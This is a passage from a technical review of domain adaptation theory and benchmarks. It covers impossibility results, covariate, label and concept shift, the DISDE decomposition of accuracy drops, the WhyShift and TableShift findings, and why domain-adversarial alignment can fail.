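Researchers who have some target labels can reduce the effect of λ. Ben-David and colleagues (2010) also analyse training on a weighted mixture, with weight α on the target error and 1 − α on the source error. The resulting bound multiplies both the divergence and λ by 1 − α, so they matter less as the target data get more weight. Too much weight on a small target sample makes the model unstable, so the best α balances this instability against the divergence and λ. For a VC dimension of 1,601 and a combined divergence and λ of 0.715, values close to those in the review experiments, the bound is lowest when the source data are ignored altogether once there are about 3,130 labelled target examples, even if the supply of source data is unlimited. If the combined figure were twice as large, about 780 would be enough.

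For problems without target labels, *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) describes the researcher's uncertainty as a probability distribution over possible combinations of source, target and labelling function. The paper defines posterior target label uncertainty as the uncertainty about the target labels that remains after seeing the data. It proves that this quantity sets a lower limit on the error of any learner and gives a way to estimate it from the sample. This approach is more informative than assuming that λ is small, but its answer depends on the initial distribution, which the researcher has to supply.

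### Why a shared labelling function is not enough

Ben-David's objection that covariate shift is "practically vacuous" without limits on the labelling function later became a set of theorems. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) considered three assumptions: covariate shift, similar input distributions, and a small λ. They proved that no algorithm without target labels is guaranteed to succeed under covariate shift and only one of the other two assumptions.

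Their example of covariate shift with similar inputs places source and target points alternately along a line. In a version with six points each, the source points are 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, all labelled 0, and the target points are 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, all labelled 1. Covariate shift holds because a single function, which labels even numbers 1 and odd numbers 0, fits both sets. H contains the threshold rules, which predict 1 for every number below some cut-off and 0 for the rest.

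Two threshold rules disagree on the numbers between their cut-offs. Any such stretch contains about as many odd numbers as even ones, so the shares of source and target points that fall in it differ by at most one-sixth, which is half the divergence. The best cut-off for both domains together lies between 0 and 1. It classifies every source point correctly but only one of the six target points, so λ is 5/6. With a thousand points in each domain, half the divergence would be 0.001 and λ would be 0.999. By this measure of divergence the domains would be almost identical, but a rule that fitted the source perfectly would be wrong about nearly the whole target.

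A better algorithm would not help, because the learner would receive the same data if every even number in the target had the label 0, and H also contains a perfect rule for that target.

Ben-David and colleagues say the outcome of the example stays the same if the even numbers, which are missing from the source, are each given a very small probability there. This responds to the possible objection that the example is unfair because missing inputs break the importance-weighting identity, as the previous section explained. With this change the source technically covers the target, but a sample of realistic size is unlikely to include any of the points that matter.

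Covariate shift with a small λ fails for a simpler reason. Suppose a drug trial includes only patients over 60, none of whom has side effects, and doctors want to give the drug to patients under 20. H contains rules of the form "patients younger than t have side effects". If none of the young patients would have side effects, t = 0 is right for both groups. If all of them would, t = 40 is right for both groups. λ is 0 in either case, but the doctors cannot tell from the trial which case is true.

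The same paper analyses a method that reweights the source sample so that it resembles the target sample on every set where two rules in H disagree. For some pairs of problems with identical training data, this method greatly improves the result on one problem and makes it much worse on the other. This is consistent with the identity in the previous section, which requires the exact weight for each input and a source that covers the target. Resemblance on a limited family of sets is a weaker condition, as the example of the odd and even numbers shows.

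### How much data covariate shift can require

Even when the source covers the target well, the necessary samples can be enormous. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, proved this for covariate shift under very favourable conditions, and Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, states the theorem in full. Every input is at least half as likely in the source as in the target. The learner also knows a very simple class of rules, with a VC dimension of 1, that contains a perfect rule for the target. No algorithm can guarantee an error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ in all such problems if

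s + t < √((1 − 2(ε + δ)) N)

where s is the number of labelled source examples, t the number of unlabelled target examples and N the number of possible inputs.

A simple case shows where the square root comes from. Suppose there are a million possible inputs, and half of them, in no discernible pattern, have the label 1. All inputs are equally likely in the source. The target contains either only the inputs with label 1 or only those with label 0, so the learner has to find out whether "always 1" or "always 0" is the perfect rule. The only useful evidence is an input that appears in both samples, because its label is known from the source. With 500 examples from each domain, the expected number of such matches is 500 × 500/1,000,000 = 0.25, so there will usually be none. With 1,000 from each, which is the square root of a million, the expected number is 1.

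A million possible inputs is a small number. Forty yes-or-no questions have about a trillion combinations of answers. With that many inputs, and ε and δ both at 0.1, the theorem requires about 810,000 examples. Most of these can be unlabelled, as Ben-David and Urner also showed in settings where they could nearly match the lower limit. With a million inputs, 100 labelled source examples and 10,000 unlabelled target examples produce the same expected number of matches as 1,000 of each.

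In most real problems similar inputs usually have similar labels, but the theorem also covers problems in which they need not. Ben-David also describes conditions under which covariate shift leads to guarantees. If the importance weights are bounded, a rule's target error is at most its source error times the largest weight. The largest weight in the disease test is 1.6, so the old rule's target error is at most 0.2 × 1.6 = 0.32, which is much lower than the limit of 0.90 in the table. A learner that can make its source error arbitrarily small can therefore do the same for its target error, without any target data. Noisy labels keep the source error above zero, so the guarantee soon becomes useless as the largest weight grows. With a source error of 0.2, a largest weight of 5 raises the limit to 1.

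Another guarantee assumes that the boundaries between classes mostly run through regions with few inputs, so that close neighbours usually have the same label. Giving each target input the label of its nearest source example then works if the source is dense enough wherever the target is. But the part of the error limit that depends on the number of source examples, m, shrinks only as m^(−1/(d+1)), where d is the number of measurements per input. With twenty measurements, halving that part takes about two million times as many source examples.

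### Is the assumption still defensible?

The strongest argument for assuming covariate shift is that, without target labels, researchers must make some untestable assumption. Wu and colleagues note that strict conditions such as covariate shift or label shift at least make principled algorithms possible. Assuming a small λ instead is also untestable without target labels.

In their impossibility paper, Ben-David and colleagues proposed three requirements for a good assumption. An expert in the subject should be able to judge roughly whether it holds, it should be mathematically precise, and it should be strong enough to guarantee that some algorithm succeeds. They thought very few assumptions then in use met all three.

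Covariate shift does well on the first two. A doctor can say whether patients with the same test results should have the same risk of disease in another hospital, and a linguist can say whether the grammar of biomedical abstracts differs from that of newspapers. It is harder to judge whether λ is small, because λ depends on both the hypothesis class and the subject. Few doctors could say whether one linear layer on top of a particular neural network could fit the data from both hospitals.

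Covariate shift meets the third requirement only if the researcher also makes assumptions about how well the source covers the target and how simple the labelling function is. Papers that use covariate shift to dismiss λ leave out these assumptions. Label shift meets the first two requirements about as well as covariate shift does, since a doctor can also judge whether a disease produces the same symptoms in both hospitals. The need for an explicit assumption therefore doesn't justify making covariate shift the default.

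## Which shifts occur in real data?

How often covariate shift holds depends on the kind of data. It fits photographs fairly well when people have labelled them by sight. It fits tables about people less well, because a table usually leaves out some of what determines the outcome. Researchers have measured how well it fits census and traffic data, but there is much less evidence for medicine and language.

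### How image benchmarks are made

Researchers usually test deep learning methods for domain adaptation on a few public image collections. Office-31, from 2010, has about 4,100 pictures of 31 kinds of office object, such as mugs and staplers. Some come from Amazon product pages, and the rest were taken in an office with a webcam or a better camera. VisDA, from 2017, has twelve classes and uses renderings of 3D models as the source and photographs as the target. DomainNet, from 2019, has about 600,000 images in 345 classes and six styles, including photographs, paintings and sketches. WILDS, from 2021, has ten datasets in which the shift comes from a real application, such as moving to a new hospital or a later year.

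The first three were built in much the same way. The builders chose one list of classes and then collected images of every class in every domain. For most of DomainNet, they searched for each class name together with the name of a style, and people removed the results that didn't fit. A mug is therefore labelled "mug" whether it is painted or photographed.

This procedure keeps p(y|x) nearly fixed because the person who checks a label sees the same image as the model, so x contains almost everything that determined y. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives this as the reason to expect little concept shift in computer vision, unless the labels are very noisy. But these benchmarks can't show how common concept shift is elsewhere, because the procedure used to build them nearly rules it out.

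The procedure does not keep p(y) fixed. In DomainNet, some classes have many sketches and few paintings, and others the reverse. One of the WILDS datasets contains pictures from automatic wildlife cameras, and a species that is common at one camera may never appear at another. Such changes do not affect p(y|x) if every image clearly shows its class, but they do when an image is ambiguous. For example, a photograph of a desk might reasonably be labelled "monitor" or "keyboard". If the target domain has many more pictures collected as keyboards, the same photograph is more likely to be labelled "keyboard" there.

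WILDS also includes a dataset whose labels can't be determined from the images alone. The model estimates the wealth of African villages from satellite images, and the true values come from household surveys. Two villages in different countries could look the same from above but differ in wealth, so p(y|x) can differ between countries.

### Do images cause labels?

The assumption that p(y|x) stays fixed is easiest to justify when x causes y, and researchers disagree about whether images cause their labels or labels cause images.

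*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) uses the example of handwritten digits. Somebody decides to write a 7 and then makes the marks on the paper, so the class causes the image. The paper calls the task of predicting a cause from its effect anticausal. On this view, covariate shift is not the obvious assumption for digit recognition.

By contrast, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) argue in *Invariant Risk Minimization* that in annotated image datasets the image causes the label, because a person wrote the label after looking at the pixels. p(y|x) should therefore often be the same everywhere.

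The two papers mostly refer to different labels. One is the digit the writer intended, and the other is the digit a reader sees. These are usually the same, so the disagreement is easy to miss. In VisDA, the order of class and image even differs between source and target. In the source, somebody chose a 3D model of a bus and rendered it, so the class came first. In the target, people labelled buses in existing photographs, so the image came first.

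The causal direction is a poor guide to which shift occurs in image benchmarks. In VisDA's source domain, the class causes the image, which would normally be a reason to expect label shift. But that reasoning assumes that p(x|y) is the same in both domains, and most image benchmarks exist to study what happens when it isn't. In VisDA it differs by design, since a rendered bus doesn't look like a photographed one. Even so, p(y|x) stays stable because the images are clear enough for anyone to name the object.

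### Splitting a drop in accuracy

For other kinds of data, researchers need a way to measure how much of a model's loss of accuracy comes from a change in p(x) and how much from a change in p(y|x). Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) propose Distribution Shift Decomposition (DISDE) for this in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*. The method needs labelled examples from the target, and is meant for cases where there are enough to test a model but too few to train one.

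The difficulty is that p(y|x) can be compared only at inputs that occur in both domains. DISDE therefore constructs a shared distribution of inputs, which is high where the source and target densities are both high:

p_C(x) ∝ p_S(x) p_T(x) / (p_S(x) + p_T(x))

The model stays fixed throughout. Let r_S(x) be its average loss on source examples with input x, and r_T(x) its average loss on target examples with the same input. The increase in loss from source to target is then the sum of three terms:

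- E_C[r_S(x)] − E_S[r_S(x)], the effect of moving from source inputs to shared inputs
- E_C[r_T(x) − r_S(x)], the effect of the change in p(y|x) on the shared inputs
- E_T[r_T(x)] − E_C[r_T(x)], the effect of moving from shared inputs to target inputs

Here E_S, E_C and E_T are averages over the source, shared and target inputs. The first and third terms add up to the part of the drop caused by the change in p(x).

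For example, suppose a diagnostic model is wrong for 10% of older patients and 30% of younger ones, and the source has equal numbers of each. In the target, three-quarters of the patients are younger, and the model is wrong for 40% of them and still 10% of the older ones. Under the formula for p_C, 64% of the shared patients are younger, which is between the source's 50% and the target's 75%.

| Patients | Error rates for each age group | Overall error | Increase |
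|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Source | 20.0% | |
| Shared | Source | 22.9% | 2.9 points |
| Shared | Target | 29.3% | 6.4 points |
| Target | Target | 32.5% | 3.2 points |

The error rate has risen by 12.5 points. The change in p(y|x) accounts for 6.4 of these, or 51%, and the larger share of young patients accounts for the other 6.1.

No sample from the shared distribution is available, so DISDE reweights the source and target samples. Like the method of Bickel and colleagues, it trains a classifier to predict whether an input came from the source or the target. If the two samples are the same size, each example's weight is proportional to the probability that it came from the other domain. In the example, a young patient has a 60% chance of being from the target and an older patient a 33% chance. Examples that the classifier can't confidently assign to either domain get a reasonable weight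 in both samples, and those that clearly belong to one domain get almost none.

These weights are probabilities, so none can exceed 1 before rescaling. This makes the estimates more stable than those from ordinary importance weighting, where a few rare patients could dominate the result. Cai and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions on the classifier, the estimates are approximately normally distributed in large samples, so a researcher can compute a confidence interval for each term.

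### What DISDE counts as concept shift

DISDE splits the drop in performance into only two parts, with no separate term for label shift or conditional shift. Their effects are mostly included in the term for p(y|x).

In the disease test from the first section, the conditional shift raised the old rule's error rate from 20% to 30%. DISDE attributes about 9.6 of those 10 points to p(y|x). In the label shift, the disease became rarer and the error rate stayed at 20%. DISDE attributes a rise of 3.7 points to p(y|x) and an equal fall to p(x). So when researchers report that most of a drop in performance comes from p(y|x), the cause may be that a class became more or less common. Cai and colleagues note that researchers can look for label shift by putting y in place of x, but this is a separate analysis.

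"Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift" tests DISDE on constructed shifts, using US census data to predict whether a person has a job. In one test, the model was trained on West Virginia without education as an input, then tested on Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. Accuracy fell from 70% to 61%, and DISDE correctly attributed a substantial part of the drop to p(y|x), which differed between the states because education was missing from the inputs. In another test, the model was trained only on people aged 25 or under and tested on the general population. DISDE attributed that drop to p(x), mostly to inputs that were rare in the training data, and age was the input that best distinguished the two samples.

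They also applied it to satellite images from WILDS, where the task is to classify land use. The training images date from before 2013 and the target images from 2016 or later, with a different mix of world regions. For a network with standard training, the largest terms came from the change in the distribution of its features. This fits the expectation that images with human labels have mostly covariate shift. However, this is only one dataset, and they compared features from the network's second-to-last layer rather than the images.

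### WhyShift

Liu, Wang and colleagues used DISDE to study many real shifts. Their benchmark, WhyShift, has five datasets. Three come from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey, and the tasks are to predict whether someone earns at least $50,000, moved house in the past year, or has public health insurance. The tasks for the other two are to predict whether a road accident is severe and whether a taxi ride takes more than 30 minutes. The source and target are usually different states or cities, and in one case different years.

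Liu, Wang and colleagues trained 22 kinds of model on these data, with 200 settings for each, and report results for more than 86,000 combinations. They examined seven pairs in detail. They split each drop using the best version of XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees.

| Task | Source and target | Drop in accuracy | Share due to p(y\|x) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 points | 89% | 0.19 |
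| Moved house | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 points | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi rides | New York to Bogotá | 16.1 points | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 points | 62% | 0.38 |
| Road accidents | California to Oregon | 21.6 points | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public insurance | New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 points | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income | Younger to older Californians | 11.2 points | 0% | 0.84 |

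Liu, Wang and colleagues constructed the last pair artificially because covariate shift was prominent in only one of the natural pairs, the one comparing two years. They drew 80% of the source from one age group and 80% of the target from the other. DISDE attributed none of the resulting drop in performance to p(y|x).

The last column measures how well a model's accuracy on the source predicts its accuracy on the target, where 1 means a perfect straight line. Earlier work on images found such a strong relationship that researchers called it "accuracy on the line". If it holds, a researcher can choose the model that does best on the source and expect it to do best on the target too. In WhyShift, the relationship is strong where p(x) causes most of the drop and weak elsewhere. For road accidents, accuracy in California barely predicted accuracy in Oregon. This makes sense because a model that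 fits the source closely has learned the source's p(y|x), which is less useful when the target has a different p(y|x).

The most quoted result comes from a larger set of pairs. Liu, Wang and colleagues report that, among 169 source-target pairs with a drop of more than 8 points, shifts in p(y|x) account for more than half of the drop in 87.2% of pairs and more than 60% of it in 70.2%. But they write in their introduction that 80% of the 169 pairs are "primarily attributed" to such shifts, and they do not explain the difference. Namkoong also uses the 80% figure in a later talk, *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*.

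The number 169 is also puzzling, because 169 pairs cannot all have dropped by more than 8 points. The list of datasets gives 50 possible targets for each of the three survey tasks, 3 for taxis, 13 for accidents and 3 for the comparison between years, which adds up to exactly 169. That total includes every natural pair in the list, even the New York insurance pair, which fell by only 6.4 points. In addition, no whole number of pairs out of 169 gives 87.2%. The percentages may describe a smaller group of pairs that did pass the threshold, perhaps 47 or a multiple of it, since 41 out of 47 is 87.2% and 33 out of 47 is 70.2%. Concept shift still accounts for most of the drop in most of the pairs counted, but the exact percentage is uncertain.

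Liu, Wang and colleagues have since revised the paper and renamed it *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*. A November 2024 version covers five datasets and 60,000 configurations. The August 2025 version covers eight datasets, 172 source-target pairs, 45 methods and 90,000 configurations, so it is the better reference for the size of the study. Concept shift was again the most common type in the benchmark in both versions. The percentages above come from the 2023 version and are not results for the newer set of pairs.

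### Why p(y|x) changes in tables

Liu, Wang and colleagues suspect that concept shift is common in tables because of missing variables. Let u be something that affects the outcome but isn't recorded. The probability of the label given the recorded inputs is then an average over u:

p(y|x) = Σ p(y|x,u) p(u|x)

where the sum runs over the values of u. Even if p(y|x,u) is the same everywhere, p(y|x) will change when people with the same x have a different mix of u.

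The employment example from Cai and colleagues is missing a variable, education, just as the clinic's records were missing patients' ages. Without education in the table, Maryland's larger share of graduates appears as a concept shift, even if a degree has the same effect in both states. When Cai and colleagues added education to the inputs, the West Virginia model's accuracy in Maryland rose from 61% to 70%.

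That test was partly circular, since they had removed education themselves. The income data provide a better one. Liu, Wang and colleagues wanted to find out where p(y|x) had changed between California and Puerto Rico, so they trained one model on each place, using DISDE's weights to make the inputs comparable, and looked for the people for whom the two models' predictions differed most. These were mainly college-educated people who worked full-time in fields such as management, finance, law and education. Such jobs depend on communication, and Puerto Ricans mostly speak Spanish, so the researchers guessed that the missing variable was English proficiency. The Census Bureau had asked about it, but the standard income dataset leaves it out. Adding it reduced the drop in accuracy from 10.3 points to 2.1.

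This is good evidence that a missing variable caused most of the drop in Puerto Rico, but it doesn't show that missing variables explain concept shift in general. The same variable made no significant difference when the California model was used in South Dakota, so something else changed there, possibly the cost of living. The task uses the same $50,000 threshold everywhere, but wages for the same job vary with local prices, which are not among the inputs.

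Causal theory assumes that the distribution of an outcome stays the same across domains once we know all of its direct causes. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024) tested whether models do better in new domains when they use only the inputs that plausibly cause the outcome. In its tables about health, employment, education and similar subjects, models that used every available input were more accurate. The paper concludes that the theory's assumptions are unlikely to hold in such tables, rather than that the theory is false. The most obvious reason the assumptions would fail is that a table rarely contains every direct cause.

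A missing variable u causes concept shift, a change in p(y|x), only if the mix of u among people with the same x differs between source and target. This may be why the artificial shift between younger and older Californians contained no measurable concept shift. Liu, Wang and colleagues point out that both groups live in the same state, so their unrecorded economic conditions are about the same.

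### How far the finding reaches

WhyShift shows that concept shift is common in some important kinds of data, but it can't establish how common it is in tabular data generally. In a talk, Namkoong described the prominence of concept shift as the team's "initial conjecture" and said that they designed new datasets because the existing tabular benchmarks focused on covariate shift. They had first looked at five widely used datasets, including ones on income, health and criminal reoffending. In each, they trained a model on the largest demographic group (white men, for instance) and tested it on the smallest (non-white women, for instance). They then calculated the relative regret, which is how much higher the model's error rate was, in proportion, than that of the best model trained on the smallest group. If the error rates are 22% and 20%, the relative regret is 22/20 − 1, or 10%.

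The relative regret was small in all five datasets, which suggests that p(y|x) was much the same across the groups. Counting pairs like these would have made covariate shift look more common. Older benchmarks contain hardly any concept shift, so a benchmark designed to include it is useful for testing methods. But the share of pairs with concept shift in such a benchmark partly reflects what its designers were looking for.

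The pairs also overlap heavily. Of the 169, 150 compare two places in the American Community Survey, and these use only three source states: California for income, Mississippi for moving house and Nebraska for insurance. If the relation between education and income in California is unusual, all 50 of its pairs will show a concept shift. The figure of 87.2% is therefore based on far fewer independent comparisons than the number of pairs suggests. The 2025 version has three more datasets but only three more pairs, so the overlap has probably not changed much unless the team replaced some of the old ones.

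The 8-point threshold also matters. Covariate shift often does little harm to a flexible model with plenty of data, as Storkey argued, and concept shift is more likely to make such a model wrong. We should therefore expect concept shift to be more common among large drops than among all shifts. Studying only large drops makes sense for explaining why models fail, but not for estimating how often p(y|x) changes.

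How DISDE divides the loss between p(x) and p(y|x) also depends on how much the source and target overlap. When an input occurs only in the target, nobody can tell whether p(y|x) has changed there. DISDE attributes the whole loss on such inputs to p(x), so it underestimates concept shift when overlap is poor. If every Puerto Rican in the data had a job that no Californian had, DISDE could not have found any concept shift. The real state-to-state pairs overlap a great deal, because the survey asks everybody the same questions.

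A poor classifier has the opposite effect. If it could not distinguish the source from the target at all, every weight would be equal, and DISDE would attribute the entire drop to p(y|x), even if only the inputs had changed. For this step, WhyShift used XGBoost, which works well on tables with a few dozen columns, so the error is probably small there. Cai and colleagues also tried other definitions of the shared distribution, and their conclusions changed little.

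### What TableShift found

TableShift, a benchmark with fifteen tasks, appears to contradict WhyShift. Its tasks include predicting whether a student at a new school will answer the next question correctly, whether a borrower will repay a loan, and whether a hospital patient will develop sepsis. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* compared 19 methods and found a correlation of 0.81 between accuracy on the source and on the target. The drop in accuracy between the two correlated with the change in p(y), at about 0.7, but not clearly with covariate or concept shift. The paper suggests, as an exploratory finding, that covariate shift rather than concept shift may explain most of the rest of the drop.

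The correlations between source and target accuracy in TableShift and WhyShift are not directly comparable, and both results could be true of the same data. TableShift pools all fifteen tasks, and some tasks are easier than others in both domains, which alone would produce a positive correlation. WhyShift takes one source-target pair at a time and tests whether models that do better on the source also do better on the target.

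The suggestion about concept shift rests on a measure that can't detect concept shift and is instead a second measure of covariate shift. The researchers trained a neural network on the source, fed it inputs from both domains, and compared its activations, without using any target labels. If p(x) were the same in both domains and every target label were reversed, the activations would have the same distribution and the measure would be zero.

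The main evidence for the suggestion is a correlation of 0.99 between this measure and the paper's measure of covariate shift. This is weak evidence even about the inputs, because two of the fifteen tasks produce almost the entire correlation. Those two tasks, both about patients in intensive care, have values above 40 billion on both measures, while no other task exceeds 44,000 on the first or 14 million on the second.

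The relationship with p(y) is more informative, but some of it is automatic, because a model that always predicts the common class loses accuracy whenever the rare class becomes more common, whatever the reason. On the task of predicting high lead levels in children's blood, twelve methods all scored 97.1% on the source and 92.0% on the target. A model that never predicted a high level would get these scores if 2.9% of source children and 8.0% of target children had one, and the change in p(y) that the paper lists for this task matches those figures. Four methods also have identical scores on the home loan task, 74.5% on the source and 43.1% on the target, which suggests that they too gave every borrower the same prediction.

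A change in p(y) doesn't show that label shift has occurred, either. In the disease test, covariate shift and concept shift also made diseased patients less common. The TableShift paper acknowledges in a footnote that it uses "label shift" loosely, so its finding doesn't rule out concept shift as a cause of the drops.

Both benchmarks also select for shifts that make models perform worse. TableShift includes only tasks where well-tuned models lose a statistically significant amount of accuracy. When the data had no obvious division, the researchers tried each plausible group as the target and kept the one with the largest drop. Some of its divisions, such as by poverty level or body mass index, leave source and target with no shared values of one variable. If that variable is among the inputs, no input occurs in both domains, so a change in p(y|x) cannot be measured.

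*TableShift* says that almost all real shifts are an unknown mixture of the three types. This is a safer reading of its results than attributing the shifts to label shift or covariate shift alone.

Later work still uses both approaches. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) studies a neural network pretrained to make predictions from tables, and includes nine datasets with distribution shift. It uses DISDE to separate the effects of p(x) and p(y|x), and also compares activations as TableShift does. Where the two methods give different results about concept shift, DISDE is more reliable because it uses the target labels.

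### Medicine and language

Concept shift is likely in medical records, since they leave out much of what affects a patient's health. Liu, Wang and colleagues mention lifestyle and socioeconomic status, which influence how common a disease is and which hospitals often don't record. But WhyShift has no medical data, and they say medicine might show different types of shift from those they found.

Medical models lose accuracy when they are used in new settings. Cai and colleagues cite a study by Wong and colleagues in which a widely used sepsis prediction model from the US company Epic performed "substantially worse" in practice than the company had claimed. On each of TableShift's seven medical tasks, the baseline model's accuracy fell by between 3.4 and 6.3 points, which is below WhyShift's threshold of 8 points. We can't tell from either result how much of the loss came from a change in p(y|x),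 and there seems to be no count for medicine comparable to the one for census data.

The same medical scans can have little concept shift for one task and a lot for another, depending on the label. If two radiologists label a scan by looking at it and use the same criteria, the situation is close to that of the image benchmarks. If the label is whether the patient died within a year, it also depends on treatment, income and other factors that aren't visible in the scan.

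This distinction also applies to language. Liu, Wang and colleagues expect little concept shift in text because the words usually contain most of what is needed to predict the label. That is reasonable when a reader assigns the label, as with spam or parts of speech, but less so when the label comes from somewhere else. In the Amazon reviews dataset in WILDS, the model has to predict star ratings, and the target reviews were written by different people from the source reviews. One customer may write "works fine" and give five stars, while another writes the same words and gives three. The text contains no information about the second customer's standards, just as a census table contains none about a person's English.

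## What goes wrong when a method built for covariate shift meets another shift?

A method that assumes covariate shift still produces an answer when p(y|x) has changed, and the unlabelled target data don't reveal the change. The disease test from the first section shows how large the resulting errors can be.

### Importance weighting with the wrong assumption

In the label-shift row of that section's table, the disease becomes rarer, falling from 50% to 20% of patients, and the share of positive tests falls from 50% to 32%. A researcher who assumes covariate shift keeps the source probabilities of disease, 0.8 after a positive test and 0.2 after a negative one, and averages them over the target's test results:

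0.32 × 0.8 + 0.68 × 0.2 = 0.392

The estimated disease rate is 39.2%, almost twice the true rate. Simply counting the positive tests would have given 32%, which is closer.

Tasche gives this formula for estimating class frequencies under covariate shift, where it is correct. Under label shift, the estimate for this test is 0.32 + 0.36π, where π is the true share of diseased patients. If no patients had the disease, 20% would still test positive and the estimate would be 32%.

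The opposite mistake, assuming label shift when the shift is covariate shift, is just as serious. In the covariate-shift row, 20% of tests are positive and 32% of patients are diseased. A researcher who assumes label shift takes the test to still detect 80% of the diseased and wrongly flag 20% of the healthy. The researcher would then conclude that no patients are diseased, because false positives among healthy patients would already account for all the positive tests.

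Under concept shift, importance weighting can favour the wrong prediction rule. Suppose the probability of disease after a positive test falls from 0.8 to 0.4, as in the concept-shift row, while the share of positive tests rises from 50% to 80%. The importance weights are then 1.6 for positive tests and 0.4 for negative ones.

| Rule | Source error | Weighted estimate of target error | True target error |
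|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the test | 20% | 20% | 52% |
| Everyone is healthy | 50% | 68% | 36% |
| Everyone is diseased | 50% | 32% | 64% |

The best rule for the target is "everyone is healthy", but it gets the worst weighted estimate. If the model has to give everyone the same answer, the two possible answers do equally well on the unweighted source data. With the weights, the researcher would choose "everyone is diseased", which does worse on the target than tossing a coin. More data would not help, because these calculations already use the exact weights.

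Simplifying the inputs can turn a covariate shift into another shift. In one of Tasche's examples, a measurement centres on 0 in one class and 1.5 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. Suppose the second class is people with a disease, who make up 30% of the source. In the target, the measurements centre on 2.5 and p(y|x) is the same as in the source. Averaging p(y|x) over the exact measurements gives the correct share of diseased people, about 76%. But if the researcher records only whether each measurement is above 0.75, the same calculation gives about 56%. Most target measurements above 0.75 are far above it, so a "high" reading is a stronger sign of disease in the target than in the source.

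### How adversarial alignment works

Liu and colleagues describe learning invariant features, which have the same distribution in source and target, as the most widely used idea in deep unsupervised domain adaptation. A well-known version is the domain-adversarial neural network, or DANN. Ganin and Lempitsky introduced the method in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, and Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, extended it. The network has three parts:

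- The feature extractor g turns an input x into a list of numbers, the features z = g(x).
- The label predictor uses z to predict the label y.
- The domain classifier uses z to predict whether the input came from the source or the target.

In the image experiments, each training step uses a batch of 128 images, half from the source and half from the target. The network computes features for every image. It then computes the label predictor's loss on the source images, whose labels are known, and the domain classifier's loss on the whole batch.

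Training normally changes each parameter in the direction that reduces the loss, which is the opposite of the gradient. The label predictor and the domain classifier both learn in this way. The feature extractor also learns to reduce the label loss, but it learns to increase the domain loss. It therefore minimises

L_label − a · L_domain

where the number a sets the strength of the alignment. Ganin and colleagues start with a at 0 and raise it gradually to 1, because the domain classifier's signal is unreliable early in training. If the method succeeds, the features still predict the source labels, but the domain classifier can no longer tell source from target.

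The only unusual component is a gradient reversal layer between the feature extractor and the domain classifier. It passes the features forward unchanged and flips the sign of the gradient during backpropagation. This makes the method easy to add to almost any neural network, which probably helped make it popular.

Ganin and colleagues based DANN on a bound by Ben-David and colleagues and acknowledge that the target error can be low only if the joint error λ is low, but DANN's training does not control λ.

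### Why different class proportions cause errors

Suppose a network's features form two separate clusters in the source, one of diseased patients and one of healthy patients, each containing half the patients. In the target, only 20% of patients are diseased. Aligning the feature distributions requires half of the target patients to fall in the diseased cluster, so at least 30% of all target patients must be healthy people placed in that cluster. A label predictor that makes no errors in the source will therefore misclassify at least 30% of target patients, even if the same network could have separated the two groups perfectly without alignment.

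Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved a general result of this kind. They use the Jensen–Shannon distance d_JS, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. If the label distributions are at least as far apart as the feature distributions, any classifier h that uses the features satisfies

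R_S(h) + R_T(h) ≥ ½ [d_JS(p_S(y), p_T(y)) − d_JS(p_S(z), p_T(z))]²

The proof follows the same reasoning as the example. The classifier computes its predictions from the features, so the predictions cannot differ more between the domains than the features do. Within each domain, the distance between the predicted and true label distributions is at most the square root of the error rate. So if the feature distributions match but the true label distributions differ, errors in at least one domain must account for the difference.

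With perfect alignment, the second distance in the formula is 0. For class shares of 50% and 20%, the formula then guarantees only that the combined error is at least 3.7%, whereas the simple count above gives at least 30%. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound isn't always the tightest.

They proved the result for two classes. In *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020), Tachet des Combes, Zhao and colleagues extended it to any number of classes and to CDAN, a variant of DANN whose domain classifier receives the predicted labels along with the features. They call methods that combine invariant features with low source error "fundamentally flawed" when the label distributions differ.

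That is true of perfect alignment, but the harm depends on how much the class proportions differ. If the share of diseased patients fell only from 50% to 45%, then by the same count perfect alignment would guarantee an error of at least 5%. Alignment could still be worthwhile if the model would otherwise lose 20 points of accuracy on images from a new scanner.

### A failure with equal class proportions

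Alignment can fail even when the classes are equally common in both domains. Zhao and colleagues give an example in which each input is a single number. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −0.5 have label 1. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 1.5 have label 1. All other inputs have label 0. The rule "label 1 between −0.5 and 1.5" is correct for every input in both domains, so this is a covariate shift.

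Now let the feature extractor add 1 to every source input and subtract 1 from every target input. The features in both domains are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so no domain classifier can distinguish them. But features above 0.5 have the label 1 in the source and 0 in the target, and features below 0.5 have the opposite labels. The source input −0.25 and the target input 1.75, for example, both become 0.75, although their labels are 1 and 0. A classifier that predicts 1 above 0.5 and 0 below it therefore has a source error of 0 and a target error of 1.

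No other rule based on these features does better overall, because every rule's source and target errors add up to 1. The joint error λ has risen from 0 to 1. The feature extractor has turned the covariate shift in the original inputs into a concept shift.

The feature extractor would have worked perfectly if it had instead replaced each target input x by 2 − x. The target features would again be spread evenly between 0 and 1, but those above 0.5 would have the label 1, as in the source. DANN's objective has the same value for both feature extractors, since both give perfect alignment and allow a source error of 0, so telling which one is right would require target labels.

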